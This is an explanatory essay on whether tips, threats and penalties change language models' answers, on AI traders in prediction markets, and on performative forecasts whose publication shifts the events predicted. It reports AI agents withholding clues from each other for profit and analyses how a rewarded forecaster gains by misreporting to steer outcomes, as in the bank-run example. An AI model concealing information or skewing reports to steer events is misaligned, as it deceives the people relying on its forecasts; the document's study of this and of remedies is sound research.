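Many users believe that tips and threats improve a model's answers, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that threats tend to work. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested this on five models, using 198 very hard science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered each question 25 times with a plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight variations. Two variations included the offer of a tip, either $1,000 or a trillion dollars. Others included a threat to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy.

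None of the variations helped reliably. Of the 80 comparisons with the plain prompt, 15 were statistically significant, and 14 of those involved two Gemini Flash models. The larger effects look like reactions to the text rather than to the stake. A fake email said the model would be shut down unless it got the question right in all 100 trials. This lowered the Gemini models' scores because they replied to the email instead of answering the question. A story about a mother's cancer treatment, with a reward of $1 billion, raised one Gemini model's engineering score by nearly 10 percentage points but had little effect on the other models.

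On single questions, some prompt variations raised or lowered accuracy by as much as 35 percentage points. Much of this could be chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 attempts has a standard error of 14 points, and the experiment made thousands of such comparisons. A user who tries a tip on a few questions could easily conclude, wrongly, that it works.

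In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues ran a similar test on 23 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work for pay, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus. Accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% when it said there was no payment. When the prompt also told the model that it was a human participant in an experiment, accuracy was 68.6% with or without the promise of payment. Each figure averages 3,680 attempts, so the test would very likely have detected a difference of three points. The models also had room to improve, since they solved only a quarter of the sudokus.

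Belotti and colleagues explain this by saying a language model has no effort to hold back, because each query triggers a fixed computation. That seems too strong for models that reason before they answer, because they can vary how much they write. But the researchers set reasoning effort to high where possible and marked any answer longer than 2,048 tokens as wrong, so the models had little room to work harder for a tip. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a promised reward could make a model research a question for longer, as a larger payment might do for McCarthy's weatherman.

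### Forecasting prompts that mention a stake

Both of these experiments asked for right answers, not probabilities. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 changes to a plain request for a probability, using 100 ForecastBench questions and four models from 2024. Three of the changes mentioned a stake, and a fourth explained that a Brier score would measure the forecast's accuracy.

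| What the prompt added | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 13.4 points |
| The forecast is very important to the user's career | +0.004 | 13.4 points |
| The forecast matters personally and professionally, so don't let the user down | +0.004 | 14.2 points |
| A Brier score will measure accuracy | +0.006 | 14.8 points |
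| A tip of up to $100 | +0.006 | 16.0 points |

All four additions made the forecasts slightly worse, but no difference was statistically significant. The margins of error make it unlikely that any of them improved the Brier score by more than about 0.01. Training on the Brier score improved it by 0.021 in the experiment described in the previous section, though with a different model and different questions. Some changes of wording did matter, such as asking the models to start from a prior and update it step by step, which made the Brier score worse by 0.030.

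The tip was $100 for a "perfect forecast" of 0% or 100%, and it fell by $2 for each percentage point towards 50%, where it reached zero. The prompt doesn't say what a forecast on the wrong side of 50% earns. If it earns nothing, a forecaster that believes 70% and reports r%, with r above 50, expects 0.7 × 2(r − 50) dollars, which is highest at r = 100. The tip is then improper, like the linear score, and a model that tried to maximize it would give worse forecasts, because it would only report 0% or 100%. The models' forecasts moved less than three points towards those extremes.

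The prompt that mentioned the Brier score is harder to learn from. If a model's probabilities don't change, it may have ignored the sentence, or it may already have been reporting its beliefs, in which case a proper score gives it no reason to answer differently.

Explaining a proper score to people can make their reports less truthful. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told participants the true probability of an event and then rewarded them for reporting it with a chance of winning a fixed prize. The rule made the honest report the best one regardless of how a participant felt about risk. When participants saw exactly how their report affected their chance of winning, more than 40% of the reports were false, and the false ones were mostly too close to 50%. Reports were most truthful when participants did not see these numbers.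 People seem to misread the incentives, or to see that a small shift towards the middle barely lowers their average chance of winning while protecting them from the worst result. A model trained on a great deal of human writing about bets and payoffs might have similar habits, although the forecasts in the table moved slightly away from 50%, if they moved at all.

### Penalties that should change what a model does

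To test whether a model responds to a stated stake, an experimenter needs a task where the best response depends on the size of the stake. Deciding whether to answer a question is a better task for this than forecasting under a proper score, where the best report is the same at any stake.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used this decision in a test called RiskEval. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining to answer earns 0. If a model has confidence c in its answer, the expected score for giving it is c − (1 − c)λ, which is positive only if c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer when its confidence is above 0.5 if λ is 1, 0.91 if λ is 10, and 0.99 if λ is 100.

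The team gave ten models three sets of questions, with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. The hardest set was Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence and the share of questions they declined hardly changed. The steady confidence is reasonable, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. The models' mistake was to keep answering nearly all the questions even when the penalties called for declining most of them. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

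Wang and colleagues then used a simple rule, instead of the models' own decisions, to determine when to answer. The rule withheld an answer if the model's stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). The table shows results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. The scores are averages for penalties of 10 or more, scaled by the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with the outside rule |
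|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.85 | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The rule raised all ten models' scores, by between 0.31 and 0.69, but they all stayed negative, and a model that never answered would have scored 0. So the improvement shows that the models answered too often, not that their confidence was good enough to pick out the questions worth answering. Gemini-3-Flash was right about 40% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.89. No threshold rule can work well when confidence is that far above accuracy, unless the confidence is recalibrated first.

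#### Thresholds stated outright

In RiskEval, the model has to work out the threshold from the penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) had proposed that benchmarks state the threshold in their instructions, to make clear when a guess is worthwhile. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested such a rule on small open models. Declining earns t points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and the prompt tells the model to decline if its chance of being right is below t. Half of the prompts also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the models declined, averaged over 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

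| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised the share of declined questions by about 70 percentage points whenever the prompt included the rule. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered that share. With the line included, the models were already declining so often that the share could hardly rise. But the higher threshold also had little effect on four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions, with a largest increase of 3.4 points. The models decline when the prompt gives them wording for it, and the size of the stake has almost no effect. An evaluation that only counted how often they declined might have concluded that they were following the rule.

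Some of the models' failure is in applying the threshold rule, not in estimating how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this by telling them the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04 when the prompt included the question and 0.18 when it gave only the numbers. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model, scored 0.46 with the question included, but in the main test, raising the threshold barely changed how often it declined to answer.

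Larger models do better. Moon reports that when Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four frontier models in 2026, all four declined more often as the threshold rose. They would still have scored higher by never answering when the threshold was 75% or 90%. Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also found that large models declined more when the prompt set a higher threshold. But GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%, though it should have answered all of them, because a blind guess among the four options would have been right 25% of the time.

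Stating a threshold instead of a penalty may help, because the model then has one less step to work out. An experiment by Wu and colleagues (2025), which Moon also describes, is consistent with this. Frontier models made better choices when the prompt had them answer the question, estimate their confidence and then calculate whether answering was worthwhile, all as separate steps.

A model can be trained to follow stated thresholds, but this can fail when the threshold or the wording of the prompt changes. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or decline at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered fewer questions than at 0.5, when it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1% of the questions, but over 90% when asked to keep its reply to a few words.

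A user who faces a real penalty will probably do better by asking the model for a probability and applying the threshold separately. Moon also tested this after recalibrating the models' confidence on questions with known answers. With a threshold of 0.5, the method answered 46% of the questions, got 71% of those right, and earned more points than the "I abstain" line did. But it depends on accurate probabilities, and it sometimes scored worse than never answering when the recalibration used one set of trivia questions and the test used another.

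### Betting with play money

A bet differs from other stated stakes because the model chooses its size. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and after each round the predictors learned which of their predictions had been right. In the control group, the predictors only answered yes or no. In the betting group, they started with a million "LLMCoin" and also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction, at even odds. They could not stake more in a round than they had. Each group made 5,400 predictions over nine runs.

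The betting group was right 81.5% of the time and the control group 79.1%, a difference that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.089). Even that p-value may be too low, because the runs don't look fully independent. The nine runs came from only three models, and two of the Grok runs in the betting group had exactly the same accuracy in all four rounds. Besides the money, the prompts also differed in how they addressed the model, which was a "careful forecaster" in the control prompt and an "expert gambler and forecaster" in the betting prompt.

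Todasco found a clearer difference in learning. Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last in the betting group and by 2.9 points in the control group. Part of that difference arose because the betting group started lower, with 75.3% accuracy in the first round, before any feedback, compared with 79.4% for the control group. If the stakes made the models think harder, they should have improved accuracy from the first round.

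The bettors mostly learned which models were weak. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38%. Always predicting a right answer from the four strong models and a wrong answer from the two weak ones would have been correct 86.2% of the time, more often than either group of predictors. The comparison is a little unfair because the predictors didn't have these figures at the start, but it shows that accuracy can improve by a few points without any better judgement of individual questions.

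#### What the size of a bet reveals

Todasco considers the stakes themselves the main result, because larger bets were right more often.

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The largest bets were almost never wrong, but they made up only 3% of all bets. The overall AUC, calculated from these four groups, is about 0.62. Much of this signal may again come from knowing which models were strong. The fixed rule above, with large bets on the four strong models and small bets on the two weak ones, would have given an AUC of 0.73.

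A model that maximized its coins, as the prompt instructed, wouldn't have graded its bets like this. At even odds, a bet of s coins on a prediction with probability p of being right gains ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s coins on average. If p is above one half, every extra coin adds to the expected gain, so a bettor that maximizes its expected wealth stakes as much as it can. In the first round, a million coins would cover only about ten bets at the limit of 100,000, so the best plan was to bet the limit on each of the ten or so surest predictions and the minimum of 1 coin on the rest. With the bankrolls the models had at the start of each round, this plan would have meant around 850 bets at the limit over the nine runs. The models placed only 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more.

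So the graded stakes show caution, or perhaps just a habit of writing larger numbers next to surer answers. Caution can be sensible for a gambler who has to keep playing. A bettor whose wealth is to grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets should maximize the expected logarithm of its wealth, which falls steeply as it gets close to losing everything. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth at even odds, it maximizes

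p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The derivative, p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), is zero when f = 2p − 1. This is the Kelly fraction, named after John Kelly, who published the theory in 1956. A bettor that assigns a probability of 0.55 to winning should stake 10% of its wealth, and one that assigns 0.7 should stake 40%. An observer can then calculate the bettor's probability from its stake, which is impossible if the bettor always stakes the limit.

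*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that Kelly betting amounts to being paid by the log score. Suppose a market offers fair odds based on its probabilities, and a bettor spreads its whole wealth over the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. If the market gave the actual outcome probability q and the bettor gave it p, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/q. The logarithm of its wealth changes by log p − log q, which is the bettor's log score minus the market's. Betting its true beliefs therefore maximizes the bettor's expected log wealth, for the same reason that an honest report maximizes the expected log score.

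The simple formula can't convert Todasco's stakes into probabilities, because the models placed 150 bets at once from a single bankroll, with a limit on each bet. Even the smallest bets were right 74% of the time, so a tiny stake didn't mean the chances were close to even. The stakes give a rough ranking of the predictions, and turning that ranking into probabilities would require past results.

The bigger problem is that the control group gave only yes or no. A bet conveys more than that, but so does a probability, which the experiment never asked for. Good models can provide useful probabilities without any mention of a stake. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and requested a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that each answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of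 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). A forecaster that guessed at random among the four options and always reported 25% would have scored 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, so simply asking doesn't always work. To show that betting adds something, an experiment would have to compare bets with probabilities from the same models, on the same questions and with the same instructions about their role.

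### AI traders in prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Markets may be most useful when traders know different things, because they can then learn from each other's trades.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether AI traders can combine their knowledge this way. In each market, three agents received private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question. They then traded with an automated market maker based on the log score. A trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 earns the difference between the log scores of the two forecasts. A trader with only one chance to trade therefore does best by setting the price to its own belief.

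Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight language models and four levels of difficulty. The median market probability for the right answer was close to 1 at the two easiest levels, 0.73 at the third, and 0.5 at the hardest, which is no better than chance. The hardest level was a version of a logic puzzle in which people can see dirt on each other's faces but not on their own, and have to work out whether their own face is dirty from how the others behave. Most people manage only about two steps of this kind of reasoning, and the AI traders had a similar limit.

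Telling the agents to plan for their profits over all remaining rounds made no significant difference, and neither did longer trading or public messages. In April 2026, markets with the more capable GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right answer more often at the three easier levels. They still failed at the hardest level, but their prices tended to end near 0.5 instead of close to the wrong answer.

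A market also has a drawback for anyone who only wants to know what the agents believe. Competition for profit gave the agents a reason not to share their clues, and in 99% of the markets they on average held information back from their public messages. The three sets of clues together settled the question, so an experimenter who asked each agent for its clues and got honest replies could have worked out the answer every time.

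#### Why profits are a poor measure of forecasts

Other experiments let AI systems bet against prices set by people. Grady and colleagues gave leading models a simulated bankroll and had them bet on the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League at real bookmakers' odds. The models had detailed data on past matches and could write their own prediction programs. Every model lost money on average. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8% on average, and only three of 25 runs ended with a profit.

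The models could have lost money even with good probabilities, because the odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3% and the models had to place at least one bet, however small, on each match day. To make money, a bettor has to beat the market by enough to cover the margin. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) makes the same point about language models in prediction markets, where a model's forecasts can be accurate and well calibrated overall while the model steadily loses money.

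Kelly betting makes such losses worse when a forecaster overestimates its advantage. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and a bettor is offered even odds, which imply a probability of 0.5. If the bettor believes 0.6, it stakes 20% of its wealth, and the logarithm of its wealth grows by about 0.02 per bet on average. If it believes 0.7, it stakes 40%, and the logarithm falls by about 0.002 per bet on average. In the second case, the bettor slowly loses money despite always picking the right side, because its estimate is as far above the true probability as the one implied by the odds is below it. Professional gamblers often stake only part of the amount Kelly betting recommends for this reason.

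A model's trading profit can depend more on how much it trades than on how well it forecasts. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four real events from Kalshi, an American prediction market, and gave each trader $1,000 per event. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, lost $110.62 in total, while a program that traded at random lost $5.13. But the model bought or sold 2,077 contracts and the random program only 83, so the model lost about 5 cents per contract and the random program about 6 cents. The model's larger total loss therefore came mainly from trading too much. With only four events and one weak model, the result is little evidence about AI traders in general.

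There is less evidence about real money. Galanis notes that the trading platform Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to their accounts in May 2026. Galanis also cites a study by Sheng and colleagues (2026) in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2% to 4% a year higher than other funds. The study doesn't show whether a model forecasts better when the money is real, because the funds kept people in charge and may have differed in other ways.

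There is also no obvious reason why real money should matter to a model with fixed weights, since real and fictional account balances both reach it as text. Real profits could change its forecasts if developers used them in training, but they would then be a training reward. Real trades can also move prices, and sometimes affect the events themselves, so a trader can profit without forecasting well.

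## Forecasts that change the events they predict

A proper score rewards honest reports only if the reports don't affect the outcome. A published tariff forecast could affect the outcome, for example by leading importers to postpone their orders.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they affect the outcomes they predict. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up. A forecast has no such effect if nobody acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) overstates the case when it says that this happens "whenever a model's prediction concerns people". But people usually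 ask for forecasts in order to act on them.

### Reports that are still right after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a public forecast of prices could still come true, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the 1954 argument.

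Let f(r) be the probability of the event after the forecaster publishes the report r. A report is accurate if it is a fixed point of f, meaning that f(r) = r. On a graph with reports from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probabilities up the side, the fixed points are where the curve of f meets the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) can't be less than 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) can't be more than 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one accurate report exists.

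If the curve jumps, there may be no accurate report. Boeken and colleagues give the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above one half. Suppose distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens. Any report above 0.5 then makes the probability 0, and any other report makes it 1. Real decisions often involve thresholds like this. School counsellors, for example, may give extra attention to every student whose predicted probability is below a fixed cut-off.

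Finding a fixed point also requires knowing how readers will react. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f and that the client who pays for the forecast does not. Any error in the report is then due to the forecaster's incentives, not ignorance.

### The bank run

In the main example of Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

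f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these reports is accurate if the AI publishes it. The table shows what happens after these and some other reports.

| Report | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 (accurate) | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 (accurate) | 0.6 | 0.24 |
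| 0.9 (accurate) | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

An accurate report of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. An AI choosing between these two reports would therefore have no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank safe. Under this or any other strictly proper score, it would never choose 60%, although that report would also be accurate. The expected reward for accurate reports is a convex function of p, so an accurate report that lies between two others can't be the best of the three.

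The AI can get an even better expected score by giving an inaccurate report. Its best report is 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performatively optimal if it has the best expected score once its own effect on the outcome is counted. Among reports that keep a run unlikely, the best is about 3%, but its expected score is worse because it still leaves an 8% chance of a run, while a report of 100% leaves only a 5% chance of no run. Under the log score, the AI avoids reporting 100% because it would lose infinitely many points if there were no run. Its best report is then about 97%, and a run is still about 94% likely.

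The client could change the AI's choice by adding a bonus of 0.1 points if there is no run. If we reverse the sign of the Brier score so that higher is better, a report of 3% then earns about 0.014 on average and a report of 100% earns −0.049. When reports don't affect the outcome, adding a fixed amount for each outcome doesn't change the best report. Here it does, and that determines whether the bank fails. But the client must know in advance which outcome is good, and the bonus gives the forecaster an interest in the outcome. For the tariffs, importers and domestic manufacturers would want opposite bonuses.

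### Why the best-scoring report is usually wrong

The bank run has three fixed points, but misreporting can pay even when there is only one. Suppose the tariffs have a 0.7 chance of ending if nobody publishes a forecast, and that a published report moves this probability 30% of the way towards the report. Then

f(r) = 0.7 + 0.3(r − 0.7),

and 0.7 is the only fixed point. The 0.3 is the forecaster's influence, meaning how far the probability moves for each unit of change in the report. Perdomo and colleagues use the same kind of rule in an example about a biased coin.

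If the forecaster reports 0.7, the probability stays at 0.7 and the expected Brier score is 0.210. If it reports 0.85, the probability rises to 0.745 and the expected score is

0.745 × 0.15² + 0.255 × 0.85² = 0.201.

The inaccurate report is better by 0.009. To see why, split the expected score into the penalties for misreporting and for the event's uncertainty, as in the first section:

(r − f)² + f(1 − f).

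Here the forecaster can also reduce the second part, by making the event more predictable. Reporting 0.85 adds 0.011 to the first part but lowers the second from 0.210 to 0.190.

To find the best report in general, write the expected score as r² + f(r)(1 − 2r) and set its derivative to zero. This gives

r − f(r) = f′(r) × (r − ½).

The error in the report equals the influence times the report's distance from one half. In the tariff example, the error is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is the gap between 0.85 and 0.745. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of influence, with the fixed point kept at 0.7.

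| Influence | Best report | Resulting probability | Error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | −0.05 | 0.208 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.201 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.180 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.060 |

In the top row, readers react against the forecast, so the forecaster understates the probability to raise it. When the influence is positive, the forecaster overstates the probability. Both strategies make the event more certain. Once the influence reaches 0.375, the best report is 1. Beyond that point, the error shrinks as the influence grows, because a forecaster with nearly total influence can make almost any report accurate.

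When the influence is small, the forecaster gains little by misreporting. At an influence of 0.1, the best report improves the expected score by only 0.0005. Larger stakes increase this gain without changing the best report. If the client multiplies the score by a thousand, the best report at an influence of 0.3 is still 0.85, but the gain from giving it rises from 0.009 points to 9.

### Whether a different score would help

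Other proper scores have the same problem for the same reason. As described in the first section, every proper score comes from a convex curve G, whose height at p is the expected reward for an accurate report of p. A report of r earns the height of the tangent line at r, measured at the event's actual probability. Its expected reward is therefore

G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r),

where G′ is the slope of the curve. Setting the derivative to zero gives

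(r − f(r)) × G″(r) = f′(r) × G′(r),

where G″ measures how sharply the curve bends. For the Brier score, G′ is 2r − 1 and G″ is 2, which gives the earlier formula.

Suppose the forecaster starts from an accurate report and changes it very slightly. The misreport itself barely lowers the expected reward, because a tangent line is very close to the curve near the point where they touch. The shift in the event's probability, however, changes the expected reward in proportion to the slope of G. So a small enough misreport in the right direction always raises the expected reward, unless G is flat at that point or the report has no influence there. G is flat at no more than one point, which for the Brier score is 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is accurate is zero, leaving aside reports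 of exactly 0 or 1.

The error can still be small. Dividing both sides of the last formula by G″ shows that the error equals the influence times G′/G″, so the designer needs a curve that bends sharply relative to its slope. The error can be as large as half the influence under the Brier score, but is never more than about 0.22 times the influence under the log score. In the tariff example, switching from the Brier score to the log score would lower the best report from 0.85 to about 0.79 and the error from 0.105 to about 0.07.

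#### Two outcomes

For a yes-or-no event, a designer who knows the maximum influence can make the error as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues use the exponential curve G(r) = e^(Kr)/K, for which G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere. If the influence is at most 0.3, setting K to 30 keeps the error below 0.01.

The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. The expected loss from a small misreport is proportional to how sharply the curve bends. With K at 30, the curve bends e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million) times as sharply at 0.75 as at 0.25. A human expert might be paid millions of dollars for accuracy at one probability and a few cents at another. An AI system trained on this score would get almost no signal about events with low probabilities. Much milder unevenness probably explains why the Beta(8,8) reward improved calibration least in the experiment with five training rewards.

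No other score avoids this. To keep the error small, G″ has to be a large multiple of G′, so the slope G′ has to grow exponentially. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any score that guarantees a small error, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalty for the same misreport grows exponentially as the guaranteed error shrinks.

Even an almost accurate forecaster can still choose between fixed points. With the exponential score, the newspaper's AI would report slightly more than 90%, and the bank would probably fail. With the mirrored score, which puts the high stakes at low probabilities, it would report about 10%. A designer who knows which report is safe could choose the score that leads to it, but would then be using the score partly to choose the outcome.

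#### Three or more outcomes

With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose the tariffs can end, be suspended or stay in place. The possible reports now fill a triangle with a corner for each outcome, and G is a bowl above it. Contour lines connect the reports at which the bowl has the same height.

Suppose that when the forecaster moves its report sideways along a contour, readers react by moving the true probabilities uphill, where accurate reports earn more. The forecaster gains from the uphill move in proportion to the slope of the bowl. It loses from the sideways misreport only to the extent that the slope changes direction along the contour. A contour that surrounds the middle of the triangle is fairly long and can't turn sharply everywhere, so on its straighter stretches the forecaster gains more than it loses. Making the bowl steeper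 increases the gain and the loss together. With only two outcomes, the reports lie on a line, so a forecaster can't move sideways.

The theorem rules out a perfect score, but the errors it proves unavoidable are tiny. For small influences, the error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities, is about 0.013 times the influence. A good score for several outcomes might therefore produce reports that are accurate enough for most purposes.

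#### Errors in a simulation

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five outcomes, using a score equivalent to the Brier score. For each outcome, they randomly drew the probabilities that would result if the forecaster declared that outcome certain. If the forecaster divided its probability among several outcomes, the result was the average of those draws, weighted by the reported probabilities. They generated 1,000 such rules for how events respond to forecasts and dropped 52 because the search for the best report took more than two minutes.

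In the remaining 948 runs, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. The middle half of the runs had distances between 0.042 and 0.138. The best report was on average 0.15 away from the fixed point. The errors tended to be larger when the influence was greater (a correlation of 0.31) and when the fixed point was further from equal chances for all five outcomes (0.41). This fits the formula for two outcomes, where the error depends on both the influence and the distance from one half.

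These forecasters had unusually large influence over the events they predicted. The researchers' regression line implies an average influence of about 0.56, and at an influence of 0.3 it gives an error of only 0.04. The reaction rules were also random rather than based on data about real readers. So the simulation shows that errors of several percentage points are common when a forecaster has a lot of influence, but not how often real forecasters have that much.

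### Audits

If no score works perfectly, a client might instead audit the forecaster, an option Chan (2022) considers in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. A client who suspects a financial institution of misreporting could subpoena its documents and fine it if they show a different estimate. In Chan's model, the expected fine rises with the gap between the reported probability and the event's probability before the forecast has any effect.

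Adding audits to a proper score reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The expected fine is lowest when the report is honest, so a slight misreport barely raises it. But the gain from influencing the event is proportional to the size of the misreport. Chan shows that for every strictly proper score, however large the fine, the honest report is best only if the underlying probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. In the tariff example, an expected fine equal to the squared gap lowers the best report from 0.85 to 0.74, and a fine ten times as large lowers it to 0.71.

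Chan proposes replacing the score with a fixed fee and keeping the fines. The fines give the forecaster a reason to be honest, and without the score it no longer gains from making the event more certain. Chan suggests this could work for human experts but doubts it would work for algorithms, since it is unclear how to impose an audit's penalty on them. A developer could subtract a fine from a training reward, but to calculate the fine, the developer would need to know the underlying probability and would then not need the forecast.

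Passing the audit also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Chan models an election in which a confident forecast makes the favourite's supporters less likely to vote. If the favourite's underlying chance of winning is 0.7 and the forecaster honestly reports 0.7, the chance falls to about 0.67, so the published forecast is slightly too high.

### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues take the more direct approach of subtracting the uncertainty term, f(1 − f), from the Brier score. A forecaster gains from making events certain because the score includes this term. Without it, only the squared error would remain, and the best reports would be exactly the fixed points. The client doesn't know f, but can estimate the term if the same report applies to many similar events.

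For example, suppose a bank's model gives 100 loan applicants the same probability of default, r, and charges them all the same interest rate. If a share s of the n applicants defaults, the score is

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The first part is larger on average than the squared error because s varies by chance, and the second part corrects for this exactly. The expected score is therefore (f(r) − r)², however strongly the forecast affects the applicants. This works for two or more applicants, as long as their outcomes are independent.

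The client has nothing to average for a one-off event like the end of the tariffs, which either happens by the deadline or doesn't. The method also treats all fixed points as equally good. If the newspaper's AI made its forecast for many similar banks, reports of 10%, 60% and 90% would all get a perfect score.

Other remedies change when the forecaster is scored or how it learns. A developer can reward the forecaster only for answers that nobody reads ("Counterfactual oracles: rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads"). Some training methods lead to fixed points even with an ordinary proper score ("Whether a rewarded forecaster would try to steer events").

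### When accuracy is not enough

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed point is the right goal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can reduce its expected loss by learning the current pattern or by steering events towards one that is easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues consider steering a fault because it makes reports inaccurate and gives the forecaster a goal other than honesty. Much of the machine-learning research has a different aim. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models perform well on the data those models bring about, and a model can do that by steering.

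Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, argues that calibration is too weak a goal when forecasts affect events. A forecaster can always achieve it, even when a tiny change in the forecast makes the event's probability jump. Some forecasting rules stay nearly calibrated against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so they also work when the outcome merely depends on the forecast. But the resulting forecasts may be useless. Suppose the event's probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower otherwise. A forecaster that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its expected Brier score is about 0.25. If it forecast 0 instead, the event would have a probability of 0.01, and the expected score would be 0.01.

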